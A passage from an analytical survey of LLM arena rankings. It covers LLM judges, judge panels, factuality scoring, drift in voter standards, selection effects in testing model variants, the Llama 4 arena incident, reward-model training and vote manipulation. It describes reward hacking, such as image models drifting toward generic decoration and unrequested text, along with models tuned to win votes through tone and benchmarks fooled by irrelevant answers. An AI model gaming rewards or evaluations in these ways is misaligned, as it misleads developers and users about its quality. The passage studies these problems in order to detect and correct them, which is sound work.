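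In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt give evidence that appearance and quality are hard to separate. They had five LLM judges compare answers to questions from five benchmarks with known solutions, then ranked the answering models with a Bradley–Terry fit. The rankings correlated with those based on accuracy, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. In about 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. A ranking based on those pairs alone still correlated with the accuracy ranking, with a tau of 0.68.

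The features that decided those pairs were therefore more common in accurate models' answers. Some were superficial, such as repetitive text. An answer's chance of winning varied between 0.81 and 0.29 depending on whether it contained such text, but this effect disappeared when one answer was right and the other wrong. Correcting for style and self-preference barely changed the study's ranking of the models. However, the study used questions with correct answers, which many arena prompts lack.

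Style control also adjusts only for the features it measures. A model that gains votes through flattery or a cheerful tone keeps that advantage unless those traits correlate with length or formatting. A single β for length can be wrong for individual tasks. If judges prefer longer answers for one kind of prompt and shorter ones for another, the average effect may be close to zero even though length affects both.

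A developer who wants to predict votes needs the difference between the judge's β and the voters' β. If these are 0.45 and 0.25, the judge rates a model whose answers are one unit longer about 35 Arena points too high. Removing style from the judge's scores alone would put this model 43 points too low against uncorrected votes. The judge's scores and the votes therefore need the same correction, which LMSYS applied to both in its figure of 98.6% agreement for Arena-Hard.

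### Several judges instead of one

Another approach is to combine judges from different companies and hope that their biases cancel out. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, with less bias towards any one family and at less than a seventh of the cost.

The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice and make independent errors, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if all nine make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

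In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent the judges on such a panel are. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. For two datasets, the models decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority choice as correct.

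To convert shared errors into a number of independent judges, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling:

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would count as no more than about 2.6.

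Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench's answer pairs and compared the panel with its best member. The fourth column shows how well the panel would have done with independent errors:

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent errors | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
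| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

This is consistent with the 2024 result. The best single judge can beat a panel, but a developer without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 percentage points below the panel, so using the panel is safer than picking one judge at random.

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than expected. On MNLI, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. Methods that weighted some judges more heavily closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of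 independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another.

Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items, on which people also disagree. But Kohli estimated that ten human labels would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the number for the nine models. The exact figure for arena battles may differ, since none of these tests used arena votes. Still, a majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges also reproduced the voters' ranking less well than the two best judges did.

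A panel works best against a preference that only one judge has. If one of five judges raises its own company's win rate by 0.10 and the other four are neutral, the panel raises it by only 0.02. Correcting each judge towards the panel's consensus can also reduce such a preference, but neither method removes one that all the judges share. For example, all five of Han and Kim's judges underrated Mistral's models, and averaging their scores would still leave those models' win rates 0.12 too low. At that size, the error would make a model appear about 85 Arena points weaker than an equally strong opponent.

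## What voters reward, and how it changes

A proxy that predicted every vote correctly would still repeat any fault in the votes. Voters rarely check facts, they are not a random sample of the people who use language models, and their standards change over time. Comparing a proxy with votes can't reveal errors that voters missed or show that the voters are unrepresentative, because the votes are the standard of comparison.

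### Votes and facts

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched an optional version of its text and search rankings that also counts factual accuracy. The default ranking still leaves accuracy out. Voters can easily reward a mistake stated confidently, because checking claims by hand is slow and people increasingly ask models about subjects they don't know well.

Arena starts with a random sample of battles. It splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that a web search could settle, such as a president's age but not whether the president is doing a good job. Automated search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects these estimates using a set of claims that it has already verified. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap gives it a larger fractional win. Some answers contain no checkable claims, so Arena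 needs rules for them:

| Checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| In both answers | Fractional win for the more accurate answer |
| In one answer, true on the whole | Tie |
| In one answer, false on the whole | Loss for that answer |
| In neither answer | None, though the vote still counts |

The Bradley–Terry fit then combines the votes and the factual results, weighting votes at 75% and facts at 25%. Suppose a model wins 60% of the votes against an opponent but averages 40% in the factual comparisons. The fit gives about 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, and the model's lead shrinks from 70 Arena points to 35. Leads at the top of the ranking are much smaller, and a 7-point lead in votes disappears if the model averages less than 47% on facts.

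At launch, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. Answers averaged five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were spread at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady, while OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. For comparison, MUFG Americas' *AI Weekly 7 24 Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's copy of Arena's late-July ranking, lists Claude models in the first four places, Muse Spark 1.1 fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol eleventh and Ernie 5.1 thirty-second.

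Nearly every company's newer models did better with voters, but Arena found that only OpenAI's became steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series. Across all models, the correlation between voter scores and accuracy was positive but weak, so even an automated score that matched the voters perfectly would be a poor guide to which models make false claims. A developer could run a factual check alongside a reward model, since the check doesn't need voters.

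The factual score has its own weaknesses. It averages over claims, so an answer with only two claims, both correct, beats one with nine correct claims out of ten, and a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong dose. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find useful. A model that never makes a claim can't lose a factual comparison, and only the votes keep it from ranking high. The search agents can also be wrong, so the factual score is a proxy for truth, just as a reward model's score is a proxy for votes.

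Style control addresses the same worry less directly, by removing the estimated advantage of length and formatting whether the answer is right or wrong. It can be hard to tell which feature voters respond to. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes from the French government's arena, found that the apparent effects of formatting, length and language overlap a great deal.

### Whether a vote records a preference

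Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether a recorded choice reflects a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and from a measurement artifact, which arises when a person misreads the task. A genuine preference should stay much the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

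The evidence comes from two sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first, called PRISM, there were 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In 44 of the 136 cases the two exchanges were exactly the same, and the researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

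These figures don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes, because the scores had already differed widely in all 44 cases. A person's scores on a 100-point scale can also vary even if they would pick the same answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

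In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025, including over 1,000 on prompts that were only a greeting. Voters picked a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, compared with 72.5% of all battles. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary, since the answers barely differed. But a voter may really prefer a plain "hello" to one with three emojis. Showing voters some of their old battles again would help show whether their choices were arbitrary.

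Arbitrary votes, like a judge's random errors, shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Votes on greetings made up less than 1% of that sample, and even if 10% of all votes were random, a 70-point lead would fall only to 63 points.

Random votes cannot make a proxy look better than it is, because no proxy can predict them more than half the time on average. If 20% of votes were random and a reward model matched 80% of the rest, its overall agreement would be about 74%. High agreement on new battles is therefore evidence against widespread random voting.

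Constructed preferences are harder to detect. If voters with no strong view tend to pick the answer with more headings, a reward model can learn that habit and match their votes well, even though the same voters might choose differently if they had to use the answer. Unstable judgments can also lean in one direction. In the second data set, PluriHarms, the less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did. In 18.6% of cases, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful.

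The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form than originally stated. Agreement with votes shows that the votes follow a pattern, but that pattern may reflect voters' passing impressions rather than their settled views.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena's published votes contain no demographic information, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compares groups of voters in the 2025 data using only the language of their prompts. The four most common languages were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese.

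Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 400 topics and found that software development and AI made up about 30%. One puzzle, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", came up 205 times with small changes in wording. Model rankings varied by topic, so a site with fewer programmers might have a different leader.

The French arena has a similar bias. According to *compar:IA* (2026), its visitors are volunteers who tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. They may also type short, simple prompts to test the models instead of asking for something they need.

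A paid panel can recruit people whom an arena would miss. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe one called HUMAINE, with participants from the UK and the US. They recruited set numbers of people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose their own topics, as on Arena, but the two sets of conversations differed considerably:

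| | Arena, April–July 2025 | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Unpaid visitors | 23,404 people paid £9 an hour |
| Shortest conversation | One message | Three messages |
| Topics | About 30% software and AI | 12.9% health, 8.8% sports, 8.1% technology |
| Ties | 27.5%, including "both are bad" | 10% |

A typical session took 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in pay. The panel ranked 28 models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a probability of 95.6%. It also led Arena's text ranking in October 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, though two Claude models and GPT-4.5 were tied with it within the margin of error. This is some evidence that arena voters are not wildly unusual, but it doesn't show that the rest of the two rankings would agree.

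Age made the largest difference within the panel. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Some of this is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so noise alone should have moved the ranks about as much for political and ethnic groups.

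Such a difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of younger people prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of older people do. On a site where 80% of voters are younger, A wins 57% of the votes and leads by about 49 Arena points, and a proxy that matched those voters perfectly would also put A first. In a population where 30% are younger, A wins 49.5% and is slightly behind.

The panel has flaws too. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, and they present the panel as a remedy for the flaws of arenas. People who sign up for paid studies are also self-selected, even after weighting. Because HUMAINE's conversations were longer than Arena's and covered different topics, any difference between the two rankings could come from the task instead of the voters. A cleaner test would have a representative panel vote on the same battles that arena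 visitors judged.

An operator can correct for an unusual mix of prompts by giving some topics more weight, and Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose the weights. Correcting for an unusual mix of voters would require knowing who they are.

### Rising standards

Arena's voters became harder to satisfy between 2023 and 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with models that stayed the same, which were either dated versions that companies had promised not to change, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, or open models with fixed weights. Arena collected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024.

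The researchers compared votes on each pair only with other votes on the same pair. New models joining the site therefore could not affect the result. In statistical terms, they estimated

chance of a "both are bad" vote = pair's own level + *b* × months since May 2023,

where *b* is the monthly change they wanted to measure. It came to 1.71 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.1. On average over the period, voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time, so a rise of that size is large. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

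Harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, a redesign of the site or a different crowd could each have caused the rise. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations by repeating the estimate on narrower sets of votes or with extra controls:

| Other explanation | Votes or trend examined | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with one question | 1.30 |
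| Changes in how the models ran | Models whose answers kept the same average length | 1.16 |
| Redesigns of the voting page | Trend between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different people voting | Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Voters tiring of the site | Each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 |

The rise remained in every test, although some estimates are clearly smaller than 1.71. The last row compares newcomers who arrived at different times. Later arrivals were stricter from their first vote, which suggests that they already had higher standards, perhaps from using better models elsewhere. But they may also have been different kinds of people, and the study identifies voters only by network address.

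Voters seem to have become harsher gradually, as the models they were used to improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next.

Voters did not change their minds about which model was better, at least in 2024. When they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no trend between January and August. That share had fallen by several points in 2023, but few people were voting then. The average could also have stayed flat in 2024 while the share rose for some pairs of models and fell for others. The study's data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards kept rising at the same pace after that.

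### Reward models trained on old votes

These results suggest that an old reward model would still predict which answer wins, but that may not be enough to reproduce Arena's scores. The scores also depend on how often voters pick a winner, because a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side.

If 64% of votes are decisive, the average in the study by Chen and colleagues, a model that wins two thirds of the decisive votes against a weaker one scores 60.7% and leads by 75 Arena points. At the measured rate of change, only about 44% of votes on the same pair would be decisive a year later. The stronger model would then score 57.4% and lead by 52 points, even though it still won two thirds of the decisive votes.

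A reward model trained on the earlier votes would still predict the 75-point gap. It would rank the two models correctly, but it would score a new model too high if that model beat its opponents and too low if it lost to them. The error would be largest for models much stronger or weaker than their opponents and negligible for models of similar strength.

Voters' tastes can change as well as their standards, and this could affect how models rank. Arena calls preferences "a moving target" and lists changing expectations, styles of interaction and uses among the reasons. If voters grew tired of long answers with many headings, a reward model trained when they liked such answers would keep giving higher scores to the models that write them. The old votes in Arena's training data cover more kinds of prompts and answers, but only the recent ones show what people want now.

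The recent votes used to retrain a reward model have to come from people. The model's own verdicts contain no information about how voters have changed, so training on them would only reinforce its existing preferences. If automated votes replaced human votes entirely, the model would keep applying the standards of its last training data, and nobody would see that they no longer matched those of voters.

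Even detecting a small decline in agreement takes a steady supply of votes. A fall from 72% to 70% requires about 8,000 votes before the change and 8,000 after it, for 80% power at the usual 95% confidence level. Arena's text ranking gained more than that in a day during 2026. A developer with a small arena, or one interested only in legal questions in Polish, could wait months for enough votes.

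Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the arena as a reference. In their data, 17 of 18 frequently judged models appeared to be getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that change, which reduced the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The drawback is that some visitors have to keep judging old models, which leaves fewer votes for new ones.

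Whether to remove the drift depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether its model has become worse since last year should remove it, but a proxy meant to predict today's votes should follow it.

### The case for votes

When a request has no single correct answer, as with a cover letter, the better response is the one that suits the person who asked. That person knows things an outside judge doesn't, such as how much detail they wanted or how formal the employer is. For these requests, the user's preference is part of what a ranking is supposed to measure.

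Arena points out that rewarding style, some features of which researchers often treat as bias, isn't wrong in itself, because a chat model has to communicate. Headings, for example, can help someone find the relevant step in long instructions. If Arena's factual score put 100% of its weight on accuracy and none on votes, a model could avoid every penalty by making no checkable claims.

People can also judge an answer as a whole when they can't judge its parts. In the HUMAINE panel, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but an overall tie only 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, their clear favourite, ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of standard tests. Petrova and colleagues take this as a sign that tests don't measure much of what people value in a conversation. It could also mean that participants overlooked mistakes the tests would have caught, and the two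 rankings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The defence is strongest when the voter can see everything that matters, as when judging the tone of a letter. It is weaker for a question about drug doses, because the person asking usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one without looking it up, as the graduate students in LMSYS's test did.

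## Selecting and training models against the score

A score that tracks quality among existing models can stop doing so once developers aim at it. Voters reward useful answers, but they may also reward a cheerful tone. Among models that nobody built with the score in mind, usefulness may explain most of the differences in score. But a developer who wants ten more points will look for the easiest way to get them, and changing a model's tone is easier than making it more useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is now usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

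Fast automated scoring makes it easier to optimize models for a score. Arena says its reward model ranks models in under an hour. With a reward model that fast, a developer can compare hundreds of variants without waiting for votes, or use the reward model to guide training.

### Why the best of ten looks too good

Picking the highest score among several model variants exaggerates quality even when they are all equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants with about 4,800 votes each, which gives each score a standard error of 5 points. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, and the developer keeps the highest.

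Let Φ(*z*) be the chance that one variant's error is below *z* standard errors. The chance that all ten errors are below *z* is Φ(*z*)^10, which reaches one half at *z* = 1.50. The average of the largest error is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard errors, because it is occasionally much larger. On average, the winner's score is therefore too high by

1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points.

This selection effect grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the square root of the number of votes:

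| Equally good variants | Average excess with 4,800 votes each | Average excess with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 24.7 |

In the text ranking that IT之家 reported for 6 September 2026, only 13 points separated first place from eighth. A gain of 8 points would have put the eighth-place model within 2 points of third, and a gain of 11 would have tied it with second.

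Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is still 5, the highest-scoring of ten will appear about 17 points above the average variant. About 14 of those points are real and 3 are luck. The developer has found a variant that voters prefer, though perhaps only for its tone.

Collecting more automated votes from a reward model removes the luck but not the model's own errors. Suppose its scores for equally good variants are too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring of ten variants will again look 7.7 points too good on average, the highest of 100 about 12.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 16. The developer needs human votes on the chosen variant to discover the error.

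### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Researchers at Cohere, which enters its own language models in the arena, worked with academics to examine how other companies used it. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covers about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It counts 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March 2025. A company could release the variant it preferred, and the other variants' scores stayed private.

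The researchers also tested the effect themselves by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. This 17-point gap is ordinary noise, since the margin on the difference is about 29 points. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. That 38-point gap slightly exceeds its margin of about 34, so voters probably preferred one version.

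Large companies' models also appeared in more battles. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Extra battles narrow the margin of error and give a developer more prompts to learn from. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Companies that ran their own models could record every prompt those models received, while developers whose models ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

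Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from arena battles. GPT-4o then compared their answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

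| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on the knowledge test MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 Arena points, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Arena data helped with arena-like prompts but not with general knowledge. Only an LLM judge compared the answers, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much voters would have preferred the third model.

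### Arena's reply

Arena disputed several of the claims and accepted some of the recommendations. Its main objections were these:

| Claim | Arena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let some companies test many variants | The policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 | The policy covered private tests but did not mention multiple variants |
| Large companies got preferential treatment | Any developer could submit variants, and Arena had tested nine for Cohere | Access was open in principle, but developers may not have known how much testing was possible |
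| Testing variants can add 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it fades | Arena's figure is realistic for luck alone |
| Identical models can get substantially different scores | Their confidence intervals overlapped | Arena is right about this pair |
| Open-source models had only 8.8% of the data | Open models had 40.9% | The first figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama |
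| Arena data can raise performance by 112% | The test used Arena-Hard and an LLM judge | Arena is right that this was not a gain in votes |

The first dispute is about one sentence in the arena's policy. LMSYS (2024) published a policy describing how it would test an unreleased model and share the result privately. In its reply, Arena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that all developers could test multiple variants. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, added that statement.

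The researchers give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. Picking the best of ten would gain 100 points only if the variants' measured scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than sampling noise produces. The simple formula, adjusted for ties, gives a gain of about 12 points for 50 equally strong variants with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's figure of 11.

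Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes this luck from the benefit of finding a variant that voters really prefer, and argues that helping developers find such a variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is a reasonable defence of the score's accuracy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, because a company that can test 27 variants is more likely to find a popular one than a company that tests one.

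### What changed, and what fresh votes can remove

Arena first planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced on 18 September 2025 applies to any model first tested anonymously. Arena now also publishes a list of retired models. The researchers had found that 205 models had almost stopped receiving battles, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

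The researchers recommended that Arena publish every private score and cap the number of variants a company could test at once, for example at three. Of their recommendations, these two would have limited selection most, but under its current policy Arena still reports private results only to the developer and sets no fixed cap.

New votes would remove the selection effect from the score at once if Arena discarded the private votes at release, but would only dilute it if Arena kept them. In the second case, at 430 new votes a day, an 11-point excess from 3,000 private votes would fall to about 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes (about five days) and to 1.1 points after 27,000 (about nine weeks).

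Arena's policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the private votes still count. Arena has restarted a count at least once, in July 2026, when without giving a reason it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onward.

Collecting new votes does not remove an advantage that comes from what voters actually like. If a company picks the variant with the most appealing tone, later voters will probably like that tone too, and the score will stay high.

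### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the arena. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the arena version.

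LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles, said it would add the public version to the arena and promised to update its rules.

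The selection effect cannot explain this case by itself, because the experimental and public versions behaved differently. More votes on the experimental version would have measured its popularity more precisely but given no information about the public version. The remedy was to collect votes on the public version.

Arena's current rules address part of this problem. A developer that wants a public score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, but the current version no longer includes that option.

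None of these rules stops a developer from training the public model itself to win votes.

### Which reward models are good to train with

A reward model that predicts votes well may still be a poor guide for training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, is meant to predict which reward models will produce language models that people like.

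The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B and had it write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers paired that answer with another of the 16. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices, which made the copy more likely to give the chosen answers and less likely to give the ones paired with them. Arena visitors compared the nine copies and three unmodified models for six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes, with each model appearing in about 2,000.

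| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Change from the original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

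The margin on each change is roughly ±14 points, so four reward models clearly helped, and the other five had no detectable effect. Larger reward models did not reliably do better. The largest came last, and one with 8 billion parameters came second.

Frick and colleagues checked which measures, all available without training a model, would have predicted this order. The best predictor was accuracy on individual votes, excluding ties. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories had a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome and predicted it better than average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category. A reward model's accuracy at ranking existing language models had almost no correlation with the outcome, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it.

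In this kind of training, the reward model compares answers from the same language model, so an ability to identify generally strong models helps little. Reproducing Arena's ranking is therefore not enough reason to choose a reward model for training.

The evidence for particular measures is weak. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96. The researchers also compared many measures across many categories, so the best measure benefits from the same selection effect as the best of ten variants. RewardBench was unlikely to correlate strongly because the researchers had picked reward models that already scored highly on it.

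Choosing from more answers can also make the results worse. In another test, the reward models picked the best of up to 32 answers to programming tasks, and a program checked whether the chosen answer was correct. Having more answers raises the chance that one is correct, but also the chance that the reward model overrates a wrong one. Many of the reward models began choosing worse answers as the number grew.

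### Training image models on five million votes

Arena has since trained models on its own votes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from about five million votes on images. They used it to train two existing image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's visitors.

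The preference reward was not enough by itself. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the quality of the images soon levelled off and then fell. The images drifted towards generic decoration and left out things the prompt had asked for. The team therefore added other rewards and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the results with images from the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. They repeated the test with PickScore, a public reward model trained on other people's choices between images:

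| What training rewarded | Win rate with Arena's reward model | Win rate with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for unwanted additions where the prompt calls for strict adherence | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Average of that model and one trained with checks for known exploits | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The exploits included adding unrequested garbled text and making an image photorealistic when the prompt asked for an illustration. An automated check looked for these faults and cancelled any preference reward that a faulty image had earned. The win rate was 63.5% with cancellation, but 52.6% when the team instead gave extra reward for passing the check, which made passing it another target.

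Arena's visitors then compared the trained models with others in the live ranking. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1202 points, enough to win about 60% of battles against its original version. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, above every public open-source model. Arena announced that FLUX.2-dev had reached second place, but four public models in the paper's table score higher, so the announcement probably refers to open models only.

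Arena's visitors preferred the new images in live votes, but other people might not. The training prompts came from Arena's traffic, the reward model was trained on Arena's votes, and the final test ran on the same site. Some of the gain could come from a closer fit to this audience, and the study included no human test outside Arena.

The results with PickScore are some evidence that the images also improved more generally. PickScore was not trained on Arena's votes, yet the model trained with it did nearly as well as the one trained with Arena's reward model when Gemini was the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it had the higher win rate, 62.3% against 57.2%. Fitting Arena's voters in particular therefore can't explain most of the improvement measured by the automated judges. But both models were trained on Arena's prompts, and both judges were proxies. A stronger test would have people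 who don't use Arena compare images generated from another source's prompts.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone can also try to raise a score without improving the model or even making its answers more appealing. Researchers have shown that automated benchmarks can give high scores to answers that contain nothing relevant to the prompt. A high win rate from an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence unless someone has read a sample of the answers.

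Rankings based on human votes are also vulnerable to manipulation, especially when the leading models are close. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tested this on a public set of 57,477 arena votes on 64 models. Reversing three carefully chosen votes or removing five changed the leader, while up to 30 random changes hardly affected the overall order.

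Such a small change can reorder two models only if their scores were almost equal, which a confidence interval would already have shown. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which two models had to swap places and end with intervals that did not overlap. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes on average across their seven data sets. In the arena data, reversing only 12 votes was still enough to meet it at the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place.

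These figures do not carry over directly to Arena's live ranking, which uses millions of votes and filters out some suspicious voters. The researchers could also see the whole data set when choosing which votes to change. They recommend that operators use the same analysis to find ranks that a handful of votes would decide, and then collect more votes or delay the update.

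## Correcting a judge with a small number of votes

A developer can collect thousands of cheap verdicts from an automated judge, get human votes on a small random sample of the same battles, and measure how far the judge's verdicts differ from the votes on average. Subtracting this average error removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. In the main test on arena data, however, the method reduced the number of votes needed by only about 17% to 26%.

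### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a new model wins 58% of a judge's verdicts on 10,000 battles that have no votes. Another 500 battles, drawn at random from the same source, have both a verdict and a vote. In these the model wins 57% of the verdicts but only 52% of the votes, so the judge overrates it by 5 percentage points. The corrected win rate is 58% − 5%, or 53%. In general,

corrected win rate = mean verdict on battles without votes + mean of (vote − verdict) on battles with votes.

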